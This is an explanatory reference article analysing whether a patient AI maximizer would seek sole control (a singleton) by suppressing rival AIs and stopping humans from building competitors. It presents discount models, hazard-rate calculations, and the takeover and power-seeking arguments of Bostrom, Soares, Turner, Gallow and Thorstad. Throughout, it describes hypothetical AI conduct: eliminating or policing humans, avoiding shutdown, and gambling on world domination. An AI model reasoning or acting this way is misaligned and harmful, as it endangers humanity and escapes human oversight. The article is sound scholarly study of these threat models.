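# Would a Patient AI Try to Eliminate Every Rival First? The Singleton as a Security Goal

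## What a patient maximizer and a singleton are

A patient maximizer is an agent that ranks its options by the total amount of something they would produce over all future time, and that weights later amounts the same as present ones, or nearly so. A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top and nobody able to challenge it. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence predict that a patient maximizer would try to create a singleton with itself at the top before doing much else. They reason that it would lose almost nothing by delaying its other plans, but almost everything if another agent took control first. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the agent weighs the future against the present and on what sole control consists of.

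### Weighing the future

The "something" can be anything that comes in quantities, such as paperclips, digits of pi or years of happy life. When results are uncertain, a standard maximizer ranks plans by the expected amount, an average in which likelier outcomes count for more. It also needs a way to add up amounts that arrive at different times.

Economists usually add them with discounting. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* traces the standard formula to Paul Samuelson in 1937. If u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are the amounts in successive years, the total is

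V = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives next year's value relative to this year's. The discount rate r expresses the same thing as a yearly rate, with δ = 1/(1 + r), so a unit of value that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ today. If δ is below 1 and the yearly amounts are bounded, an endless stream has a finite total discounted value.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, it would take about 1.5 billion trillion units of value 1,000 years from now to match one unit today. At 0.1% it would take fewer than three, and at 0% it would take one. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, offers another way to compare them, the "effective horizon", which is the stretch of time that holds half of all the weight an agent gives to the future.

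| Discount rate (r) | Discount factor (δ) | Worth today of one unit in 1,000 years | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 6.5 × 10⁻²² | about 14 years |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.37 | about 690 years |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | none |

An agent that discounts the future at 0.1% a year seems patient compared with any human investor, but it is impatient on the timescale of a galaxy, since it gives a unit one million years away a weight of roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴. Any constant positive rate eventually makes the future's weight negligible, but other patterns of discounting avoid this. Hutter describes weights that fall roughly as the inverse square of elapsed time. An agent with those weights always plans about as far ahead as it has already lived, so its horizon grows with its age.

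Refusing to discount the future is a respectable position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* describes classical utilitarianism as defining the good as the expected sum of utilities over time and across generations, and Frank Ramsey built the economics of the long run on that basis. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning methods in AI, finds that discounting suits economic problems and processes that may stop at any moment, but is hard to justify for many other tasks.

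Suppose an agent doesn't discount the future (r = 0) but faces a 1% chance each year of losing everything. When it calculates expected amounts, it will weight year t by 0.99ᵗ, as if it discounted at about 1% a year. But it can act to reduce the danger, whereas an impatient agent has no reason to make itself more patient.

### Ranking futures that never end

Without discounting, one unit a year forever adds up to infinity, and so does two units a year, so "maximize the total" gives no reason to prefer either. Jonsson (2017) starts from this problem in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. Such futures can still be ranked in other ways. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) describes the approach common in growth economics, which compares finite running totals instead of infinite sums.

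D(T) is the amount by which plan A's running total exceeds plan B's after T years. The long-run average rule uses D(T)/T as T grows without limit, and the overtaking rule uses D(T) itself. Under either rule, A ranks at least as high as B if, for every ε > 0, the quantity eventually stays above −ε.

Now suppose plan A produces one unit every year from the start, while plan B produces nothing for 1,000 years and then one unit every year. From year 1,000 onwards, A leads by 1,000 units. The average rule divides that lead by T, and the result approaches zero as T grows, so the rule treats the plans as equal. It would do the same for any finite delay. The overtaking rule ranks A higher because A's total stays 1,000 units ahead.

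An agent using the overtaking rule would still not be in much of a hurry. If plan C also waits 1,000 years and then produces 1.01 units a year, it catches up with A in year 101,000 and stays ahead for good, so the overtaking rule prefers C. The delay loses a fixed amount of output, and any permanent improvement, however slight, eventually makes up for it. This holds for other rules too. Jonsson sets out five conditions on a ranking, among them that swapping the amounts of two periods changes nothing, and any ranking that meets all five puts the stream with the higher long-run average first. Delay then matters only between plans whose averages are equal. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes a criterion with this structure, bias optimality, which ranks by the average and breaks ties by the total over an early stretch.

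Both rules have defects. The average rule ignores a gain of any size if it lasts only finitely long. The overtaking rule sometimes gives no answer, as Jonsson shows with a stream that pays 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on for ever, against one that pays some amount c first and then 2, 0, 2, 0. If c lies between 0 and 2, the lead changes hands every period and neither stream stays ahead. (One repair is to average the running lead, which comes to 1 − c, so the first stream wins when c is below 1.)

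In Hutter's example, an agent receives nothing until it takes a certain action, and taking it in period k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Waiting one more period always increases the reward slightly, so an agent with a fixed lifespan acts in its last period. As the lifespan grows without limit, so does the wait, and an immortal agent never acts and receives nothing. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". A patient maximizer that could always gain a little more safety by waiting a little longer might likewise never pursue its goal. This is a reason to treat r = 0 as a limiting case and to also ask what happens when r is positive but very small.

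### One decision-maker at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. His note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

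Whether a power counts as a singleton depends on whether any independent power is close enough to interfere with it. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within that range. The universe could also contain many singletons, if they were too far apart to affect one another. For an agent whose goal extends across galaxies, controlling one planet may therefore be only a first step.

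Bostrom leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. He even allows for a singleton with no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another, joining benefits even those who don't care about the code itself, and it may spread to everyone. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate world society towards goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

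A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants might choose its policies. A machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Others can live and hold power under a singleton, as long as they can't overturn the arrangement.

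Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he calls the question open. He also thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. That permanence would be most of the attraction for a patient agent in charge of a singleton. It is also much of the danger for the rest of us, since a bad singleton would have no outside competitor to overtake or correct it.

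### A decisive lead

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the idea's history. It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage is a capability at a given moment, which its holder might use to build a singleton.

The size of the lead an AI needs depends on how capable everyone else is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination takes much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant agent may have to be safe from all existing and future attacks. An AI that could release a lethal pandemic, but could not keep its own data centres running afterwards,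 would be very dangerous but would lack a decisive strategic advantage.

Writers on strategy between states use a similar concept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "strategic monopoly" for a position in which one state's AI overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to its will. It distinguishes this from a lesser dominance that subdues adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explicitly connects the idea to singletons, arguing that the first developer of a superintelligence could use a decisive advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force and so make its dominance permanent.

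People disagree about whether any AI project could get so far ahead, and much depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. In a discussion of Bostrom's chapter in KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in its productivity. He thought a decisive lead plausible if capabilities jumped quickly and took most of the world by surprise, but saw little reason to expect one otherwise.

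Having the advantage is also different from being willing to use it, and Bostrom keeps the two separate. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats willingness as part of having the advantage, on the grounds that an option an actor would never take can hardly count as an advantage. Bostrom's usage is better for discussing how a patient maximizer would behave, because its willingness to use the advantage is what is in dispute.

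### Surviving, having no rivals, owning resources

An agent's survival, its freedom from rivals and its ownership of resources are distinct, though easily confused. A small state may survive for centuries among stronger neighbours, and a company may own vast assets that a government could seize tomorrow. Bostrom's unobtrusive enforcer has no rivals, yet it might own little beyond what enforcement takes. Survival also has a looser meaning for software than for people, since an agent whose copies carry on with the same goal may lose nothing it values when one machine shuts down.

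The distinction affects how one interprets an AI's conduct. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, and notes in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. An AI that seized a competitor's data centre might want the competitor gone, or it might want the chips. Only the first motive would make the seizure rival suppression, meaning action to stop rivals from arising or growing. Taking the chips to use towards its final goal would be expansion, if done on a large enough scale.

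Sole control can still lead to resources if the agent is patient. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a "wise singleton" as one that is patient, alert to existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. Bostrom argues that such a singleton would need only human intelligence to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. If that is right, an agent with time and no opponents can expect to gain the resources later. Resources are a less reliable route to sole control, since wealth helps to pay for defence but does not guarantee that the defence will hold.

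### The questions and the main positions

How much would a patient maximizer value being the only decision-maker, compared with sharing the world or living under another agent's rule? And how much of its early behaviour would that goal explain, compared with gathering resources, improving its abilities or staying in existence? These questions need separate answers, because sole control could be worth nearly everything to an agent and still take only a week to achieve if its rivals were few and weak.

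Some writers hold that such an agent would remove every rival before expanding, because it would lose little by waiting and a great deal if a rival defeated it. Others expect it to agree with its rivals on how to divide resources or control, perhaps by forming a singleton together. Sceptics consider a bid for sole control a bad gamble even for an agent with unlimited patience, since if the attempt failed it could lose the share it would otherwise have kept.

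## The case for removing every rival first

The argument that a patient maximizer would deal with its rivals first rests on three premises: an agent that loses control to a stronger rival never gets it back, whoever built one powerful AI can build another, and a rival is easiest to stop before it exists. An agent that accepts all three, and that loses little by postponing its other plans, has reason to stop every competing project before expanding. The premises come from different writers, most of whom were explaining why an AI might endanger humanity, not how it would treat other AIs.

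### Losing control for good

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, flatly states in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* that "A successful takeover is permanent". PauseAI is describing humanity's loss, but an AI would be in the same position if another AI took over first. The claim depends on technology. Bostrom thought surveillance and other tools might make a singleton permanent, and these would work as well for a rival as for the agent itself.

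A defeated agent couldn't expect the winner to adopt its goal later, either. In *The basic AI drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, which formally define their goals, from modification. A paperclip maximizer that loses to a staple maximizer should therefore expect the winner to keep maximizing staples.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" because he expected them in advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. He described drives to self-protection and to the acquisition of resources, but neither is in itself a drive to remove rivals. His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a system can make itself safer without removing rivals by spreading out copies of itself, so that losing any one of them matters less. Copies protect well against a fire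 or a local attack, but much less well against a rival that can find and destroy them all, which is the kind of rival the argument is about. The same essay mentions that criminal systems might accept law-abiding terms into their utility functions to avoid incarceration, so Omohundro did not assume that a system in the power of others must lose everything.

### Rivals that nobody has built yet

The premise about builders explains why an AI that has already outgrown humanity might still regard people as a problem. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument most directly in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He wrote that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but a humanity that had just produced one could produce another, which could in principle be a threat. On this view, even an AI that had disarmed every army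 could still face a future rival as long as somebody kept the chips, the expertise and the freedom to build one.

How alarming that is depends on how quickly a new project could catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects systems with human-level generality to lead quickly to systems that far surpass humans in every capacity, including military ones. If so, an AI that waited until a competitor looked dangerous might have very little time to act. It would have time to watch its competitors first if progress between those levels took decades.

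### Stopping a rival early

Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons contains a mild version of the premise about timing. He wrote that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep other agencies from catching up, especially in the technologies essential to its security. He said only that it could, and a leader that confined itself to those technologies would leave its competitors free to do most other things. He went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible, to eliminate potential threats". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes this passage in *Instrumental Divergence*.

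Soares also argues that an AI that left people free would have to either build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever superintelligence they produced next, or monitor them closely enough to catch every attempt to build one, despite their best efforts to avoid detection. He thinks taking humanity apart would be easier than either.

Paul Christiano disputed the comparison in a comment below the essay. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Christiano guessed that the extra resources an AI could gain by killing everyone would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the total.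 He argued that with so little at stake either way, even a faint preference about people would decide what happened to them.

Soares replied that his essay concerned an AI with no such preference. The book he later wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes the same position, and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, argues that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly. But this dispute is about killing, which the case for suppression doesn't require. If policing works as well as Christiano thinks, a patient maximizer can stop people from building competitors and still leave them alive. Both sides accept that an AI in charge would not let anyone build a serious competitor.

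Christiano was more worried about conflict between powerful AI systems. He noted that in a contest between equals, going a few days faster can win one side a much larger share of everything, so an AI might seize resources from humans, or trample them, to win. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. The disagreement matters here because an AI with a decisive lead can stop its rivals while they are still weak, whereas an AI among equals has already missed that chance.

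Acting early can also be fatal to the AI. According to an essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. It would depend on people for chips, power stations and spare parts, at least at first. Any early move against rival projects therefore has to spare whatever the AI still needs, and some of its suppliers will be potential rivals.

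### What a rival costs a patient agent

A simple model, devised for this reference, shows how much patience adds to these premises. Suppose sole control yields one unit of value a year, forever. An agent that leaves a rival alone still gets one unit a year until the rival takes control, and nothing afterwards. The hazard rate h is the chance per year that the rival takes control, given that it hasn't done so yet.

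The agent discounts at rate r, and both rates apply continuously. Value t years from now then has a weight of e^(−rt), and the chance that the agent is still in control by then is e^(−ht). Adding up over all future time gives

value of sole control = 1/r

value with the rival left alone = 1/(r + h)

fraction lost to the rival = h/(r + h)

A hazard of 1% a year means that the rival takes over after 100 years on average. For an agent that discounts at 5% a year, sole control is worth 20 units and sharing the world with the rival is worth 16.7, a loss of only 17%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, sole control is worth 1,000 units and sharing is worth 91, a loss of 91%. As the discount rate falls towards zero, the loss approaches 100%, because the agent would keep sole control forever but expects to lose shared control after a century.

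Now suppose the agent can make one immediate attempt at sole control. It succeeds with probability q, and if it fails the agent gets nothing from then on. (The model leaves out any expansion that the attempt delays, which would cost a patient agent little.) The attempt is worth q/r, so it beats coexistence whenever

q > r/(r + h)

The impatient agent needs an 83% chance of success, while an agent that discounts at 0.1% needs only 9%. As the discount rate approaches zero, any positive chance becomes enough.

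A rival that takes control might let the agent keep a share s of the resources. Leaving the rival alone is then worth (r + sh)/(r + h) of what sole control is worth, and q has to exceed that fraction instead. As r approaches zero, this threshold approaches s rather than zero.

| Discount rate (r) | Value lost if the rival leaves nothing | Chance of success needed if it leaves nothing | Chance of success needed if it leaves a tenth |
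|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 18% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 0 | approaching 10% |

*All figures assume a hazard rate of 1% a year.*

The share deters an attack only if the agent would lose it by attacking and failing. If the rival would leave the same share s to an agent that had attacked and lost, the threshold returns to r/(r + h), whatever s is. A patient agent would then have nothing to lose by trying. A generous rival's safety from attack therefore depends on how it would treat a failed attacker and on what the two sides could negotiate in advance.

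In this model, each removal lengthens the agent's expected time in control by more than the one before, which is why the argument covers every rival and not just the worst one. If an agent discounts at 0.1% per year and faces ten rivals, each with a 0.1% chance per year of taking over, its prospects are worth 91 units. Removing one rival raises that to 100, removing nine raises it to 500, and removing all ten raises it to 1,000. Removing the last rival therefore adds more than removing the other nine combined. A very patient agent that stops most competing projects but leaves one running has achieved only a small part of its purpose.

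### What the limit depends on

The striking result, that a fully patient agent would take any chance at all, needs several assumptions that the premises don't supply.

The argument depends on a hazard that never fades. If the chance that the rival takes control starts at 1% a year but halves every 50 years, the chance that it ever does so is about 51%. Even a very patient agent then loses at most about 51% of the value of sole control by leaving the rival alone, so it should attempt sole control only if its chance of success is above about 49%. The hazard might fade because the agent outgrows the rival, or because defence becomes so strong that neither can dislodge the other. This is in some tension with the premise about permanence, since technology that lets a winner keep control forever might also let a strong agent protect itself from rivals it never removed.

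Removing today's rivals is worth far less to an agent that can't stop new ones from appearing. Suppose that even after a successful attempt, some danger g remains each year from rebellious copies, surviving laboratories or aliens. The threshold becomes (r + g)/(r + h), which approaches g/h as r falls to zero. If removing rivals cuts the danger from 1% a year to 0.1%, even a perfectly patient agent needs a 10% chance of success. If it cuts the danger only to 0.5%, the agent needs a 50% chance.

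The case also depends on the loss of control being permanent. If a rival had a 1% chance each year of taking control, and the agent had a 1% chance each year of winning it back, the agent would expect to hold control half the time over the very long run. It would then lose half the value of sole control to the rival, instead of nearly all of it. If a failed attempt to remove the rival were still final, the agent would need better than even odds of success to justify trying.

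The last assumption is that value rises in proportion to resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* grants that utility maximization quickly leads to an interest in controlling everything, but makes exceptions for agents that are easily satisfied and agents that care only about the near future. In the model, caring only about the near future means a high r. An easily satisfied agent gets a large share of what it values from a small share of the resources, and the threshold depends on the value of that share. Even in the limit of perfect patience, an agent that gets half the possible value from a tenth of the resources would need a 50% chance of success, rather than the 10% it would need if value were proportional to resources.

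### Staking everything on tiny chances

According to the model, an agent with no discounting and no hope of mercy from its rival should give up a century of expected control for a one-in-a-trillion chance of controlling everything forever. Philosophers call this reasoning fanatical because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweigh any ordinary good, however certain. Even if the future ends after a trillion years, an agent facing a 1% hazard should still give up its expected century for a slightly better than one-in-ten-billion chance of control until the end. Many people think the reasoning has gone wrong by this point, and that an intelligent agent would not behave this way.

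One answer is that criticising the judgement of certain machines doesn't refute a prediction about how they would act. An agent built to rank actions by expected totals over all future time would act on that ranking whether or not philosophers approved. This is right, but the prediction then depends on someone building an agent with exactly that feature. A developer could instead build a system that ignores very small probabilities, or one whose utility has an upper limit.

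Putting an upper limit on an agent's utility rules out some gambles, but whether it rules out reckless ones depends on how soon the utility levels off. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, so no outcome can be infinitely good. Suppose, in the same spirit, that an agent's utility rises with its years in control, T, but levels off towards 1 according to the formula 1 − e^(−T/C). After C years, the agent has 63% of the maximum utility. Mathematically, this is the same as discounting at a rate of 1/C. With C at 1,000 years, the agent needs a 9% chance of success, just like the agent that discounts at 0.1%. With C at a million years, one chance in 10,000 is enough, though neither agent would take the trillion-to-one gamble.

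A better defence of the argument is that it seldom depends on tiny chances of success. Its supporters mostly imagine an AI with a large lead and good odds. If the hazard is 1% and the agent discounts at 0.1%, it has reason to act when its chance of success is one in eleven. The threshold also does not fall to zero if the agent expects to keep something without attacking. If a rival would leave it one part in a million, but nothing if it attacked and failed, the threshold rises to one in a million.

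Fanatical reasoning is also poor support for suppression in particular. Once one-in-a-trillion chances count, the agent must also consider the one-in-a-trillion chance that restraint will bring a larger prize, perhaps because some far more powerful civilization rewards it. Nobody knows how such remote possibilities would balance out. When an agent has only a minuscule chance of gaining sole control, the model gives a clear answer because it leaves out all the other remote possibilities.

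### Do most goals favour power?

The argument so far assumes an AI with a goal that more resources always serve. Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that agents with almost any goals would have reason to seek resources, security and the like. Gallow and another philosopher, David Thorstad, doubt this. If they are right, fewer AIs would reason like patient maximizers.

Gallow distinguishes the claim that having power would be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he says, but he isn't going to try because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. An agent's reasons for seeking anything depend on the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives.

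He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. To represent our ignorance, he assigns each possible world a random degree of desirability. Every world has the same expected desirability, the distribution is symmetrical around that value, and each world's desirability is independent of the others. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off actions, even if one is "take over the world" and the other is "take up gardening".

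Three biases appear once the choices become richer. With normally distributed desires, Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. This bias can be slight. In one of Gallow's examples, she chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. In many simple cases she also tends to keep her present desires, since a Sia with new desires might choose something the present Sia doesn't want. Finally, she leans towards choices that lead to further choices. If she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, she will probably wait, because a long list of later prizes is likely to include one she prefers.

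None of these amounts to a drive to survive or to remove rivals. Gallow describes a repeated choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. A preference for more choices would incline her to play roulette. Removing humans might leave her with fewer decisions, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Trying to remove them might also leave more to chance, since the outcome would depend on how people responded.

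Much of this doubt doesn't apply to a patient maximizer. Gallow lets Sia have desires about her own actions, so a Sia who loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt her work to conquer anyone. But a patient maximizer of the digits of pi will interrupt its calculations for a thousand years if it can calculate more digits in the end. Gallow's other example of harmless desire is a Sia who only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which makes her very impatient. His results make it harder to assume that an arbitrary AI will care about totals over all future time, but they mostly don't change the reasoning of an AI that does. The exception is that if the human response is hard to predict, then so is q, and an agent that misjudges q may attack when it should have waited.

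Thorstad's criticism, most recently in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), concerns how much power an agent would seek. He distinguishes pursuing power at all from pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs will lack any such restraint, not just that they will find power useful.

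He grants that developers may give AI systems slightly wrong goals and fail to notice. But he thinks such goals are far from ones that would lead an agent to accept the loss of humanity's future. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he described as far from the best, to imagine itself a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An obvious objection is that giving the right answer is different from acting on it, and the case for suppression concerns what an agent does when a great deal is at stake. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reports Yudkowsky and Soares's contrary view that future AIs will pursue whatever goals they develop with remarkable persistence.

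Thorstad also examines the most influential attempt to prove that AIs will seek power, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor equivalent to δ. In one example, the agent can either shut down, which leaves it in a single state forever, or enter a room it can move around in. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour entering the room as favour shutting down. In this sense, keeping options open suits most goals.

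The theorem holds for every discount factor below 1. Turner and colleagues also prove a version without discounting, and conclude from it that agents which maximize their average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Fully patient agents therefore tend to keep their options open, as impatient ones do, but this doesn't imply that they would disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that, when δ is close to 1, the best policies will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". That is close to the claim about patient maximizers, but Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for it.

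His second objection is that an easy repair might remove the threat. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If agents value having options, most of them should now choose to go there. If they wouldn't, because all of Dreamland is much the same to them, then counting options was never a good guide to their behaviour. A patient paperclip maximizer certainly wouldn't choose Dreamland, because it contains no paperclips. Its reason to avoid shutdown therefore comes from what it wants to produce, not from the number of states it could visit.

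Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could in theory have the opposite values and prefer to rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't bring him any closer to becoming one. Values come from upbringing or training, which are not random. An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes a related criticism that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that they treat an AI as wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so.

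These are strong objections to the claim that any advanced AI would seek power by default, but they are weaker against the conditional claim about patient maximizers. An agent that values only a total over all future time doesn't also value fairness or respect for law, so by definition it lacks the restraint that stops Thorstad from robbing a bank. He could fairly answer that nobody has shown such agents are likely, and the case for suppression doesn't show it either.

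Tarsney defends part of the broader claim but concedes a good deal. He represents power as the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position lets an agent achieve everything that another does, and somewhat more in every direction, then virtually any agent with goals will prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Real choices rarely meet that condition. With ten possible outcomes, an agent might have to choose between ruling one out and making one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible should rule out the terrible one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having should boost it, for an expected utility of 0.25 instead of 0.11. The two agents would not agree on which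 option gives more power.

Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can have the one it likes best. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. In the model's terms, s is large in the first case and q is small in the second. He draws a much weaker conclusion about an AI in a world of many powers, where nobody can hope for near-total control and trying for it is dangerous.

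He also leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and peppers, and are all meek enough to go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings and no reason to disempower the others. Power becomes something to fight over when agents want different things and won't give way. In an example from AI Impacts, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both. But if each wants as much as possible of one thing and doesn't care about the other, any effort and material used for painting can't be used for making cubes. Two patient maximizers with different goals would have the same conflict over everything they could reach.

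## How much suppression would come before expansion

Suppressing rivals takes time, and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach while an agent does it. But so few are lost each year that a patient maximizer could accept an enormous delay before expanding. Whether it would need such a long delay depends mostly on how quickly it could suppress its rivals.

### What a year's delay costs

The best-known estimate of what is lost by settling space late concerns humanity. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that if people built computers around every star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and used them to simulate human lives, about 10²⁹ potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. Counting only biological people, the loss would still be more than ten trillion per second.

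Bostrom took these numbers as a reason for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. He concluded that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His reasoning requires only that value add up and not shrink with time, so it applies to a paperclip maximizer as well as a utilitarian.

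Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out the yearly loss. Space is expanding ever faster, so a spacecraft that left Earth today could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away, even at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is

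c ≈ 3/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5 billion

That comes to about three galaxies. A million years of delay would reduce the total by 0.02%, and 50 million years would reduce it by 1%. Slower ships would reach far fewer galaxies (a thousandth as many at a tenth of light speed), but delay would reduce that number by about the same proportion.

The other losses from waiting look even smaller. Stars keep burning, but Ord notes that they will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Computing may even come to need less energy, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, a given amount of energy could in theory do a trillion times as much computing as it can now, if any hardware still worked in such cold. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might therefore gather matter early but wait for the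 universe to cool before using it to compute.

An agent that judges plans by their long-run average output doesn't mind a finite delay in itself, but losing galaxies still matters to it because its output would be permanently lower.

### The break-even point

Let q be the chance that the agent gains lasting sole control if it turns to expansion now, and suppose another year of suppression would raise q by Δq. If value is proportional to the matter the agent reaches, expanding now is worth q and expanding next year is worth (q + Δq)(1 − c). Waiting is better when

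Δq/q > c, to a very close approximation

An agent that is nearly certain of success should therefore wait another year if doing so cuts its chance of permanent loss by more than one in 5 billion. If its chance of success is 50%, a reduction half that size is enough.

An agent that delays expansion by 1,000 years loses about one part in 5 million of the galaxies it could have reached, or roughly 3,000 galaxies. If a millennium of suppression cut the chance of permanent loss from 1% to 0.9%, the expected gain would be about 5,000 times the loss from the delay, and the agent would accept a delay of up to 5 million years to get it.

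An agent that discounts at 1% a year loses about 1% of the value of everything that follows for each year it delays, which is 50 million times the patient agent's loss. After 1,000 years, expansion would be worth to it only 1/21,000 of what it is worth today. Suppression could justify that wait only if the agent's chance of success began below one in 21,000. For the same cut in risk, from 1% to 0.9%, the agent would wait about five weeks.

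| Discount rate (r) | Lost by waiting 1 year | Lost by waiting 1,000 years | Longest wait worth accepting to raise q from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 5 million | about 500 million years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% | about 95 years |
| 1% | 1% | 99.995% | about 10 years |

Discounting the future affects when an agent expands, but it needn't stop the expansion. Bostrom discusses this in the notes to *The Superintelligent Will*. Because nothing travels faster than light, an agent's holdings can grow only as some power of elapsed time. He expects the yearly gain to grow roughly with the square of time where matter is evenly spread, to grow in proportion to time while the agent fills the disc of the Milky Way, and eventually to fall to zero as the universe's expansion puts the rest out of reach. Exponential discounting shrinks value faster than any of these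 gains can grow. But it also shrinks the present value of the resources spent on a probe launched 100 million years from now, so sending the probe can still be worthwhile.

An impatient agent would, however, care mostly about nearby matter. If the yearly gain rose with the square of the time since expansion began, an agent discounting at 1% a year would get over 99% of the present value of its expansion from the first 1,000 years. Even at close to light speed, it could reach only matter within 1,000 light years of home in that time. It would therefore have little reason to care that distant galaxies are receding.

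Impatience can also favour delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them or greatly extend their lives. If life afterwards would be longer but no better, discounting makes them want to wait, because the danger comes at once and most of the extra years come much later. If life afterwards would be far better, discounting can make them want it sooner. The table assumes that nearly everything of value comes after expansion begins, so an impatient AI that already had most of what it wanted would likewise be in less of a hurry than the table suggests.

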